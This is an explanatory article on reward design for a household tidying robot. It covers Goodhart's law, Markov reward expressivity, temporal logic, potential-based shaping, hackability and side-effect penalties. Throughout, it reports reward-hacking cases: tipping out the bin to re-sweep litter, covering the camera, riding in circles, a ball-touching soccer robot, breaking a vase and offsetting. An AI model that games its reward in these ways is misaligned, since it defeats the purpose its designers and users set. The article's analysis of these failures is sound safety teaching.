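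Even with perfect sensors, a robot rewarded for a clean floor loses points when people make a mess. An exercise in AIMA (Russell and Norvig's textbook) represents small children as a 10% chance per step that each clean square becomes dirty. In the example room, suppose someone drops a piece of litter every fifth step and the robot sweeps it up one step later. Over the 90 steps after the first clean-up, the robot loses 18 points. If it can shut the person out of the room, it avoids nearly all of that loss. If it were rewarded for each piece it swept up instead, the same litter would earn it 18 points, and it would gain by bringing in more people who drop litter.

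A designer who can't measure cleanliness reliably may instead reward something easier to measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose success in cleaning an office is normally proportional to the bleach it uses. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may use more than it needs or pour bleach down the drain. If cleaning an office normally takes 50 millilitres, a robot that empties a one-litre bottle into the sink earns the same reward as one that cleans 20 offices.

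The designer's observation was accurate when robots used bleach only to clean. Rewarding bleach use gave the robot a reason to use it without cleaning. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. The number of pieces swept also stops tracking how clean the floor is once the robot has a reason to create more pieces.

### Tidying once or keeping tidy

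If a reward function penalizes litter after every step, the robot must keep the floor clear for as long as it runs to avoid the penalty. Some customers want only a single cleaning. Gatsby's $150 apartment cleaning ends when the robot leaves, and nobody expects the robot to clean up crumbs that fall later that evening.

Tidying once is harder to specify. The reward used earlier to explain discounting gave 1 point when the last piece went into the bin, but didn't limit the robot to one point. The robot can tip out the bin and start over, finishing the job nine times in 100 steps. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, repeating this gives a discounted return of about 1.46, compared with 0.63 for finishing once.

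The state doesn't include whether the robot has finished before, so a floor with one piece left looks the same on the first round as on the fifth. The designer can add that fact to the state and reward the robot only the first time it finishes. The robot then has no reason to repeat the job, but it also has no reason to leave the room tidy once it has been rewarded.

The designer could also end the attempt as soon as the floor is clear, but whether that works depends on the reward:

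| Reward, if the attempt ends when the floor is clear | Finishing at step 10 | Delaying the last piece until step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per piece on the floor after each step | −45 | −135 |
| +1 per piece already off the floor after each step | 55 | 865 |
| +1 per piece swept | 10 | 91 |

The last figure comes from a robot that sweeps up nine pieces, tips them out, repeats this nine times and then clears the floor in the final ten steps. Only the penalty gives the robot a reason to finish promptly. The positive state-based reward is 10 points per step higher than the penalty. This difference would be harmless if every attempt lasted equally long.

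Amodei and colleagues also discuss capping the reward. A cap on each step's reward would do nothing here, since the robot never earns more than 1 point for a sweep. Capping the total at 10 would remove the gain from dumping litter and sweeping it up again, but the designer would have to know how much litter there was at the start, and the robot would again need a record of what it had already earned.

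### Tasks that no reward on the current step can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what designers can ask for without such a record. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on the history before them. The paper proves that for some tasks no Markov reward works. One example is always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A robot that has to brush a carpet all one way faces this task. If its state contains only its position, no Markov reward can make the four policies that keep to one direction better than all the others.

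Their smallest interesting example requires an agent to choose a different action in each of two states. In a household, this could be a robot that makes a morning round and an evening round, and can either vacuum or mop on each. The owner wants one of each every day, in either order. Let V₁ and M₁ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping in the morning, and V₂ and M₂ the rewards in the evening. Ignoring discounting, the possible daily routines earn:

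| Routine | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, then mop | Yes | V₁ + M₂ |
| Mop, then vacuum | Yes | M₁ + V₂ |
| Vacuum twice | No | V₁ + V₂ |
| Mop twice | No | M₁ + M₂ |

The rewards for the two acceptable routines add up to V₁ + V₂ + M₁ + M₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routines therefore cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the evening rewards by the same factor in every routine.

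The designer can solve this by including what the robot did in the morning in the evening state, then rewarding it for doing the other job. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a reward on the latest step is enough. The designer's preferences have to meet the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, plus a new one. Under the new axiom, an earlier event can weaken a preference between two possible futures or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it. The owner's preferences break this rule, because the owner prefers mopping in the evening if the robot vacuumed that morning, but vacuuming if it mopped.

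The designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can pick out any given set of deterministic policies (those that involve no chance). For the two rounds, the designer could keep one score for vacuuming and another for mopping, and require a minimum on each. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power requires breaking at least one of their axioms.

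Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with others that differ from one of them by a single action, then solves a set of linear equations and inequalities for rewards under which the acceptable policies score higher. They ran it on random tasks in environments with a handful of states, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. For a household robot, the algorithm would need a full description of the home and a list of acceptable policies, which nobody has. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so a company may not be able to use the same reward in every customer's home.

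### Specifying the task in temporal logic

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the right penalty depends on the environment. In a version adapted to the room, a robot can carry litter to the bin by one of two routes. On the direct route, it always bumps a table once. On the second, it gets permanently wedged against the table with probability p and otherwise avoids it. The owner wants the best chance of a delivery with no bumps, so the robot should take the second route whenever p is below 1.

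Let the discount factor be 0.8, the reward for reaching the bin 1, and the penalty r for each step in contact with the table. Being stuck forever costs r + 0.8r + 0.8²r + …, or 5r. The returns are then

Direct route: 0.8 − r

Other route: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the robot avoid the direct route. If p is 0.3, the average penalty is 1.5r on the other route and r on the direct route. Raising the penalty then makes the direct route more attractive, so no penalty, however large, produces the right choice. The sum counts every step in contact with the table, while the owner cares only whether the robot touches it at all.

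Littman and colleagues propose describing such tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It has symbols for "eventually" (◇), "always" (□), "not" (¬) and "until" (U). The delivery task becomes ¬bump U delivered, meaning that no bump occurs before the delivery. Several versions of tidying also have short formulas:

| Formula | Meaning | Does endless re-dumping satisfy it? |
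|---|---|---|
| ◇clear | The floor is clear at some point | Yes |
| ◇□clear | From some point on, the floor stays clear | No |
| □◇clear | The floor always becomes clear again | Yes |

The formula ◇clear requires the robot to tidy the room once, and ◇□clear requires the room to eventually become tidy and stay that way. A robot can't satisfy ◇□clear in a home where people keep dropping things. The natural replacement is □◇clear, which requires the room to always become tidy again. But a robot could satisfy this by repeatedly tipping out the bin and clearing up the mess, so the designer would need another condition that forbids tipping out the bin.

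Littman and colleagues train an agent on a formula by converting it into extra memory. For the delivery, one added bit records whether the robot has bumped the table. If the robot earns its 1 point only when that bit shows no bump, the direct route earns 0 and the other route earns 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty or know how likely the robot is to get stuck.

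However, ordinary temporal logic is too strict for learning from experience. Suppose the task is never to drop the vase, and the robot can use a grip that never slips or one that slips once in a million steps. The less secure grip is certain to fail eventually, but no fixed number of trials can guarantee that the robot will tell the two grips apart. Littman and colleagues therefore give each "always" or "eventually" a constant chance of expiring at every step. If that chance is 10%, the less secure grip succeeds about 99.999% of the time, so confusing it with the perfect one does little harm. But the designer has to choose the chance of expiring, which determines how long "always" lasts on average.

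More recent work attaches points directly to formulas. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) includes a task in which an agent must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The agent earns 100 points if the vase eventually leaves the belt and never breaks, and another 100 if it never breaks. These formulas can specify the order and duration of events far better than a count of litter can, but they still depend on sensors. If "clear" means that the camera detects no litter, a robot can satisfy ◇□clear by permanently covering the lens.

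## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A reward for a clear floor describes the task well, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to clear the floor at least once before it can learn anything from that reward. If it starts by choosing among its five kinds of action at random, with equal chances, it takes 5,115 steps on average to clear the floor, because it has to sweep ten times without tipping the bin out in between. With 100 pieces of litter, the average would be about 6 × 10³⁰ steps. A real robot would do worse still, because most random motor commands don't pick anything up.

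Animal trainers also reward intermediate steps. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Psychologists call this shaping, and engineers use the term reward shaping for adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. A trainer can keep changing the rewards as the dog improves, but Parr doubts that this is practical with robots. Engineers more often choose the bonuses in advance and add them to the reward for the finished task.

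### Bonuses that replaced the goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a model of a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

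If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The agent earned a reward for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, so it could collect the reward again on every lap. In Parr's version, the agent gets a bonus for balancing and circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but it isn't the explanation Randløv and Alstrøm gave.

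Parr also describes a soccer robot that received a bonus for getting the ball. The robot could earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring, so it vibrated against the ball and never tried to shoot. Parr gives no details of the experiment.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, don't report such a player, but their scoring system would have discouraged one. They evolved eleven programs to play as a team in the 1998 RoboCup robot soccer competition. They didn't want the programs to learn from goals and wins alone, so they also gave credit for approaching and kicking the ball. A player's kicking score for a whole game ranged from 0 to 1 before they divided it by 100. Each goal counted for a full point, so no amount of kicking could make up for one. The team finished in the middle of the rankings, behind 17 others.

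A similar limit for the tidying robot would cap its total bonus for sweeping and have the drawbacks already described. Penalizing the robot for undoing its own progress is simpler.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to set that charge. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives a shaping reward on top of the base reward (the reward for the task itself):

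F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short line of positions, where each step earns −1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, a step right and back again earns 3 − 2 = 1, so the bicycle can gain reward forever by going back and forth. If the designer instead gives each position a potential 3 higher than the one to its left, and doesn't discount future rewards, a move right adds 3 and a move left subtracts 3. The round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

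The proof is short if one adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). Only the potentials at the two ends of the path remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for N steps:

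shaped return = base return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task has no end, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore also nearly optimal for the original one. This is useful because training seldom finds the best policy.

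Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may then produce a worse policy. Parr explains that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. If they add up to more than zero around some loop, there is a task in which the agent does best by going round that loop forever.

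Other bonuses can also be harmless in some tasks. One point per piece swept is harmless if the robot has no way to put litter back on the floor, and a designer who is sure of that can use this simpler bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

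### Potentials for the example room

An obvious potential for the room is minus the number of pieces on the floor, so ten pieces give Φ = −10 and a clear floor gives Φ = 0. Without discounting, the robot earns 1 for each piece it sweeps up and loses 10 for tipping out ten, so sweeping up ten pieces and tipping them out again earns nothing. Tearing a newspaper into strips doesn't help either, since the robot loses a point for each strip that lands on the floor and gets it back only by sweeping up the strip.

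With γ = 0.95 the rewards for single steps look odder, but the totals come out equal if there is no time limit:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps up ten pieces, then waits | 1.45 for the first piece, falling to 1 for the last, then 0 | 10 |
| Sweeps up ten, tips the bin out, repeats | The same for each piece, then −9.5 for tipping the bin out | 10 |
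| Waits throughout | 0.5 | 10 |

The total shaping reward is always −Φ(s₀), which is 10 for a room that starts with ten pieces on the floor. A robot that stands still among the litter receives 0.5 per step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common belief that going round a loop generates no shaping reward. Individual steps can give large rewards, but looping gives the robot no advantage because the total is the same for every policy.

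The incentive to clean must therefore come from the base reward, such as the earlier penalty of 1 for each piece on the floor after each step. The shaping potential only helps the robot learn sooner which actions lead to a good base return.

Ng and colleagues recommended an especially helpful potential: the best return the robot can still get from each state. With the penalty of 1 per piece and no discounting, a robot facing n pieces will lose at least (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 0 points, so the potential is

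Φ = −n(n − 1)/2

Sweeping up one piece now earns a shaping reward of n − 1, and the penalty for the remaining pieces is n − 1, so the total is 0. Waiting earns −n, and tipping out the bin earns even less. Because the best action always earns 0 and any mistake earns less, the robot can judge an action from a single step. Calculating this potential for a real bedroom would require already knowing how to tidy it, so designers have to use rough estimates such as the litter count, which the theorem also covers.

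### Mistakes that shaping preserves

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it can't correct a bad ranking. Suppose the base reward is 10 points whenever the last piece of litter leaves the floor. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, this favours looping by 14.6 to 6.3. Adding the litter potential raises both totals by 10, so looping still scores 8.3 points more.

The same is true of the original reward of one point per piece swept. If the designer keeps it and adds the potential, looping scores higher, 28.6 to 18.0. To remove the loop, the designer has to replace the point per sweep with the potential and base the goal on something else, such as the state of the floor. *medR* (2026), on learning medical treatment from patient records, notes that the guarantee is only useful if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Its own base reward is whether the patient dies, which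 is an incomplete description of good care.

Potentials in the states where an attempt ends can also change the best policy by accident. Grześ gives an example with two places where the agent can stop. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But starting from a potential of 0, it receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so the first gives it more reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

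The cause is the term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the formula above, which no longer shrinks to zero when the attempt stops after N steps. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state the attempt stops in, even if it stops only because time has run out. That state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

Over 100 steps without discounting, if the potential keeps its usual value at the end, a robot that sweeps the floor once gets 10 points of shaping reward, one that loops gets 1, and one that waits gets 0. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, all three get 10. The waiting robot gets its 10 points on the last step, even though the floor is still covered in litter.

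A designer may therefore prefer to break Grześ's rule and leave the final potential unchanged. This penalizes the robot for each piece left on the floor at the end, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot. But the penalty is then part of the goal, and the designer has to check it for mistakes like any other base reward.

### Whether shaping speeds up learning

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the robot finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects learning in Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates called Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After every step, the agent moves the Q-value for the action it took closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

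Wiewiora compared two such agents. One receives shaping rewards, and the other doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts. Their entries for state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so agents that choose actions by comparing those entries behave the same way. The designer of the example room could get all the benefit of shaping by starting each table entry at minus the number of pieces on the floor in that state.

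A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the robot gradually corrects. A poor guess can take a long time to correct. Wiewiora cites results showing that if an agent's initial values are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If actions have predictable results, values that start too high avoid this, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values it hasn't yet lowered.

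*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines the agent's first few updates. If every Q-value starts at zero, an action that earns a positive reward on the first try looks better than the untried ones, and an action that earns a negative reward looks worse. The sign of a shaping reward therefore affects early training, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

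Potential-based shaping can discourage good actions. Suppose there are 100 pieces of litter and the potential is the number already in the bin. With γ = 0.95, once the bin holds 20 pieces, sweeping up another earns 0.95 × 21 − 20 = −0.05, a small penalty for making progress. Waiting would earn −1, but a robot that hasn't tried waiting hasn't learned that. Müller and Kudenko suggest potentials that grow exponentially. If the potential doubles with every piece, each sweep earns 0.95 × 2Φ − Φ = 0.9Φ, which is always positive.

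Making the potential larger doesn't solve the problem and can cause another one. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for clearing ten pieces off the floor, and the attempt then ends with a potential of zero. If the potential is the number of pieces in the bin, the last sweep earns 1 + 0 − 9 = −8, so the robot receives a large penalty when it first finishes the job. Dividing the potential by ten raises that reward to 0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that when Q-values start at zero, the potentials have to stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

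They also tried adding a constant to every potential except the final state's. This keeps the order of the other states but changes the reward for each step that doesn't reach the final state. With γ = 0.95, subtracting 10 from those potentials raises that reward by 0.5. In a grid that an agent had to cross from corner to corner, they chose a constant to match the agent's initial Q-values. When only the goal earned a base reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps with the matching constant but failed with the others they tried.

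The results were less reliable when the agent lost 1 point per step. In some runs with the matching constant, the agent learned quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a square where time had run out before. The constant made the potentials strongly negative, so ending an attempt anywhere earned a large positive reward, much like the 10 points for the littered floor. In Mountain Car, where a neural network has to rock a car out of a valley, the network solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested. One was zero, which leaves the potential unchanged.

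An accurate measure of distance can mislead the robot too. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), on navigation with a limited view, cites maze experiments in which a reward based on distance to the goal led agents into dead ends. It also cites work from 2024 in which the length of the shortest path worked better as a guide than simple distance. For a tidying robot, a bin on the far side of the sofa may be one metre away in a straight line but five metres away by the route around it. A potential based on straight-line distance encourages the robot to push against the sofa.

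### Potential-based rewards on robots

Most early studies that found faster learning used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid, which had to run at a commanded speed using ten leg joints. The researchers added bonuses for staying upright, keeping the body at a certain height and holding the legs straight. One version gave these bonuses directly at every step, and another used them as potentials and rewarded changes in them.

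Over ten training runs each, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others. It was more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct bonuses and 2.025 for no bonuses. It was also much easier to set up, because it changed far less than the version with direct bonuses when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its usual value. When the direct bonuses were large, the robot ran less well in order to collect them. For example, it held its torso rigidly upright, although runners naturally lean and sway.

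However, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because they found that including it made training unstable. They kept it everywhere else. This change adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the exact formula. For the litter potential with γ = 0.95, the extra term is a penalty of 0.05 per step for each piece on the floor. Shaping then totals 8.0 for sweeping once, 4.7 for looping and 0 for waiting. It is no longer neutral, but in this room it favours the right behaviour. With a less suitable potential, the extra term could reward something the designer doesn't want.

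To avoid writing the potential by hand, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to judge how close a state is to the goal, and keeps improving the potential during training. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes, even if the model is wrong. If the model mistakes the ticket stub for rubbish, the robot may try binning it early in training, but an accurate base reward will eventually teach it to stop. That early mistake does no harm in a simulation, but a robot learning in someone's home would already have thrown the stub away.

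Some designers give up the guarantee that the best behaviour will stay the same so that they can use more helpful intermediate rewards. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language models that navigate websites, on the grounds that nobody knows the right potential for such a complicated task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares two kinds of bonus that aren't based on a potential. A bonus given at every step is riskier than one given once for reaching a milestone, because it can reward the agent for delaying completion. The one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best, but the agent can't collect it repeatedly.

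In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the potential form and learned the potential from five demonstrations per task. Their system, FLORA, tracks how points on the gripper and the objects move. A language model then writes a short program that turns those movements into a measure of progress, and a separate procedure tunes the program's numbers. On a real robot arm, they compared FLORA with ReWiND, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot data, and with a plain signal for success or failure.

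| Task and training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box, 20 minutes | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Inserting a peg, 20 minutes | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The learned reward also worked on boxes that weren't in its training data. Robots trained with it for 30 minutes succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with one new box and 17 of 20 with another. Robots trained with ReWiND never succeeded with either box.

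Because the terms cancel, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends with almost the same return as one that never picked it up. Similarly, a robot that sweeps up nine pieces of litter and then tips them out gets no lasting credit for sweeping. To address this, Xu and colleagues designed FLORA to record the highest level of progress so far and give a further potential-based reward when that record rises. Tipping out the bin would leave the record unchanged, so sweeping up the same litter again would not raise it.

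Their proof that this preserves the best policy assumes that the task never ends. If an attempt stops after N steps, the milestones' potential adds a final term to the return. Grześ argues that this can change the best policy unless the designer sets that term to zero, which would also remove the lasting credit that the milestones were meant to provide.

Xu and colleagues' claim that their formulation eliminates reward hacking "by construction" is too strong, even for tasks without an end. The proof rules out hacking that the shaping reward introduces, but the robot still works towards the underlying success signal. If that signal marks a room as finished when the litter is under the rug, the best policy may still be to hide it there.

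## Protecting things the reward does not mention

None of the rewards so far includes a term for the vase. Suppose it stands between the robot and the last five pieces of litter, and going round it takes one extra step. If the robot loses 1 point per step for each piece on the floor, going round the vase gives a total of −50, while knocking it over gives −45. Training therefore favours breaking the vase, because that scores 5 points higher.

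A broken vase is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that earns the robot neither reward nor penalty. Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot may do serious damage of this kind for even a tiny gain in reward. A penalty of more than 5 points would save this vase, but the designer would need more penalties for the mug, the walls, the electrical sockets and so on.

The list of penalties can get long. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot waiter that earns 1 point per dish served. It might track dirt onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine or keep serving through a power cut. The penalties also have to be in proportion to one another. Knocking over a vase is acceptable if it helps to save someone's life, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes.

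### How much a reward can leave out

Every reward function leaves something out, but some omissions are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot receives a fixed reward for each room it cleans, and the proxy reward may value the rooms differently than the owner does.

| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Safe? | Reason |
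|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | The kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The proxy puts the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth 2 to the attic's 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The proxy puts the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, which is worth 3 to their 2.5 |

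Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the intended return.

By this standard, counting litter is a poor proxy for the example room. Suppose each piece off the floor is worth 1 to the owner and the intact vase is worth 20. Clearing ten pieces and breaking the vase scores 10 on the proxy, while clearing nine and leaving the vase intact scores 9. To the owner, the first outcome is worth 10 and the second is worth 29. If the robot can bring about any combination of outcomes, the count is safe only if everything it omits is worth no more in total than a single piece of litter.

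The two safe cases in the table also assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose instead that the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, and that it faces the first pair of rewards. One policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time, which earns 0.5 on both rewards. Another always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the intended reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the intended reward, so the pair is hackable.

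Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies (those that may involve chance), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour will raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. In the three-room example, cleaning the attic 10% more often and the kitchen 20% less often raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the intended reward by 0.1.

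The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score well on the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. However, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about behaviour that training would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on the dishes but very well on what people want. They also say a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for a litter count, but a designer needs other evidence to judge how likely the vase is to break.

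### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens if a robot keeps optimizing an incomplete reward. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the reward mentions only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content, but the same numbers work for a cleaning robot. Let a stand for clear floors, b for dusted shelves, c for care with belongings and d for quiet. The owner's utility is a + b + c + d, and limited time and effort require that

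a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the home starts with a and b at 1 and c and d at 7, for a utility of 16. A robot rewarded for a + b can raise both to 5 by letting c and d fall to 5, which increases the utility to 20. But the reward keeps rising after that point and reaches its maximum when a and b are about 7.1 and c and d are 0. The utility is then about 14.1, which leaves the owner worse off than before the robot arrived, although an early check would have shown an improvement.

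Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. The conditions are that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to cause that much harm.

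The second result is too pessimistic for a vase, which can only break once. The model also assumes that reducing any attribute frees resources for the others, but smashing a vase in a far corner would gain the robot nothing. The objects most at risk are those that take time to protect, such as a vase between the robot and the litter.

A more capable robot may exploit an omission in its reward that a weaker one does not. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and tracked both the flawed reward and the intended one. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

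In one of the traffic simulations, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because the many cars already on the highway moved faster if nobody merged. The average speed went up, but so did the average commute, because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

Rewards that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights led to a fall in one case out of four, compared with four out of five for rewards that measured something different or covered too small an area. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that leaving the vase out of the reward may be worse than giving it too little weight. They also mean that a clumsy prototype's good record with vases is weak evidence of how its successor will treat them.

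### Penalizing changes to the room

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can safely optimize an incomplete reward if it leaves everything the reward doesn't mention exactly as it was. They admit that this is hard to require when nobody has a list of those things. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the adjusted reward as

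reward for the task − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the room after the robot acts, b is a baseline state to compare it with, and d measures how far apart they are. The weight β sets how much the difference matters. The designer has to choose b, d and β.

The simplest baseline is the room's starting state, and the simplest measure is the number of things that have changed from it. Suppose the robot loses β points per step for each change. In the example room, sweeping up a piece saves the robot 1 point per step but adds a penalty of β, so it will clean only if β is below 1. If it breaks the vase on step 6 of 100, it loses β on each of the remaining 95 steps, which makes going round the vase better for any β above 0.05. So in a room where nothing else moves, this crude penalty works for a wide range of β, from 0.05 to 1.

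A penalty for differences from the starting state stops working when someone else changes the room. If a resident picks the mug up off the floor and drinks from it, the robot can raise its score by taking the mug and putting it back on the floor. With β at 0.5 and 80 steps left, the robot gains about 40 points by doing this. Krakovna and colleagues tested this problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a diner eats a dish if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt.

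Another baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The resident would have picked up the mug anyway, so the robot receives no penalty for it. But the litter would still be on the floor, so a clean floor counts as a change for as long as it stays clean.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points the first time it clears the floor and loses 0.01 per step for each thing that differs from how the room would be if the robot had done nothing. If it clears the floor and then waits, it loses 9.55 points over 100 steps and ends with 0.45. If it tips the bin out straight after getting the reward, it ends with 9.45. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back on so that it would break, as it would have done without the agent.

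Offsetting goes away if the penalty compares the room after each action with how the room would be if the robot had skipped only that action. The robot is then penalized once for each piece of litter, losing 0.1 points in total, and would lose another 0.1 by tipping the bin out.

This baseline can miss delayed damage. If the robot leaves the vase on top of a washing machine that is about to start, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the robot waited, so the baseline does not count the fall against the robot. To catch this, the robot has to simulate the effects of each choice over many steps.

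The meaning of "doing nothing" also matters. For a robot carrying the vase, switching off the motors might mean dropping it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

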